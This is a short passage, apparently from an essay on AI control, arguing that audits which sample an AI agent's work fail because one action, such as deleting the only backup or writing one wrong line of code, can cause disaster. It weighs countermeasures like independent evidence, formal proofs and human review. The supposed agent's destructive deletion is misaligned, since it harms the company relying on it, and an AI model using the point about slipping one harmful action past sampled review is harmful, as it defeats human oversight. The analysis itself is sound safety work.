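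AI behaviour most clearly fails the condition that frauds be large. Changing the result of the example election takes at least 250 false readings, but an agent can delete the only backup with one command, and no known encoding spreads that command across the rest of its work. A company can sometimes get a similar effect by other means. For example, a low limit on each payment forces a thief to make many payments. The company can also require an AI's recommendations to rest on several independent lines of evidence, so that one false claim can't change the conclusion. It can't do the same for a computer program in which a single wrong line can cause disaster. If someone can state exactly what the program must do, software can check every step of a proof that it does so, and nobody needs to sample. When the requirement depends on human judgement, the company still needs someone who can find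 the wrong line.
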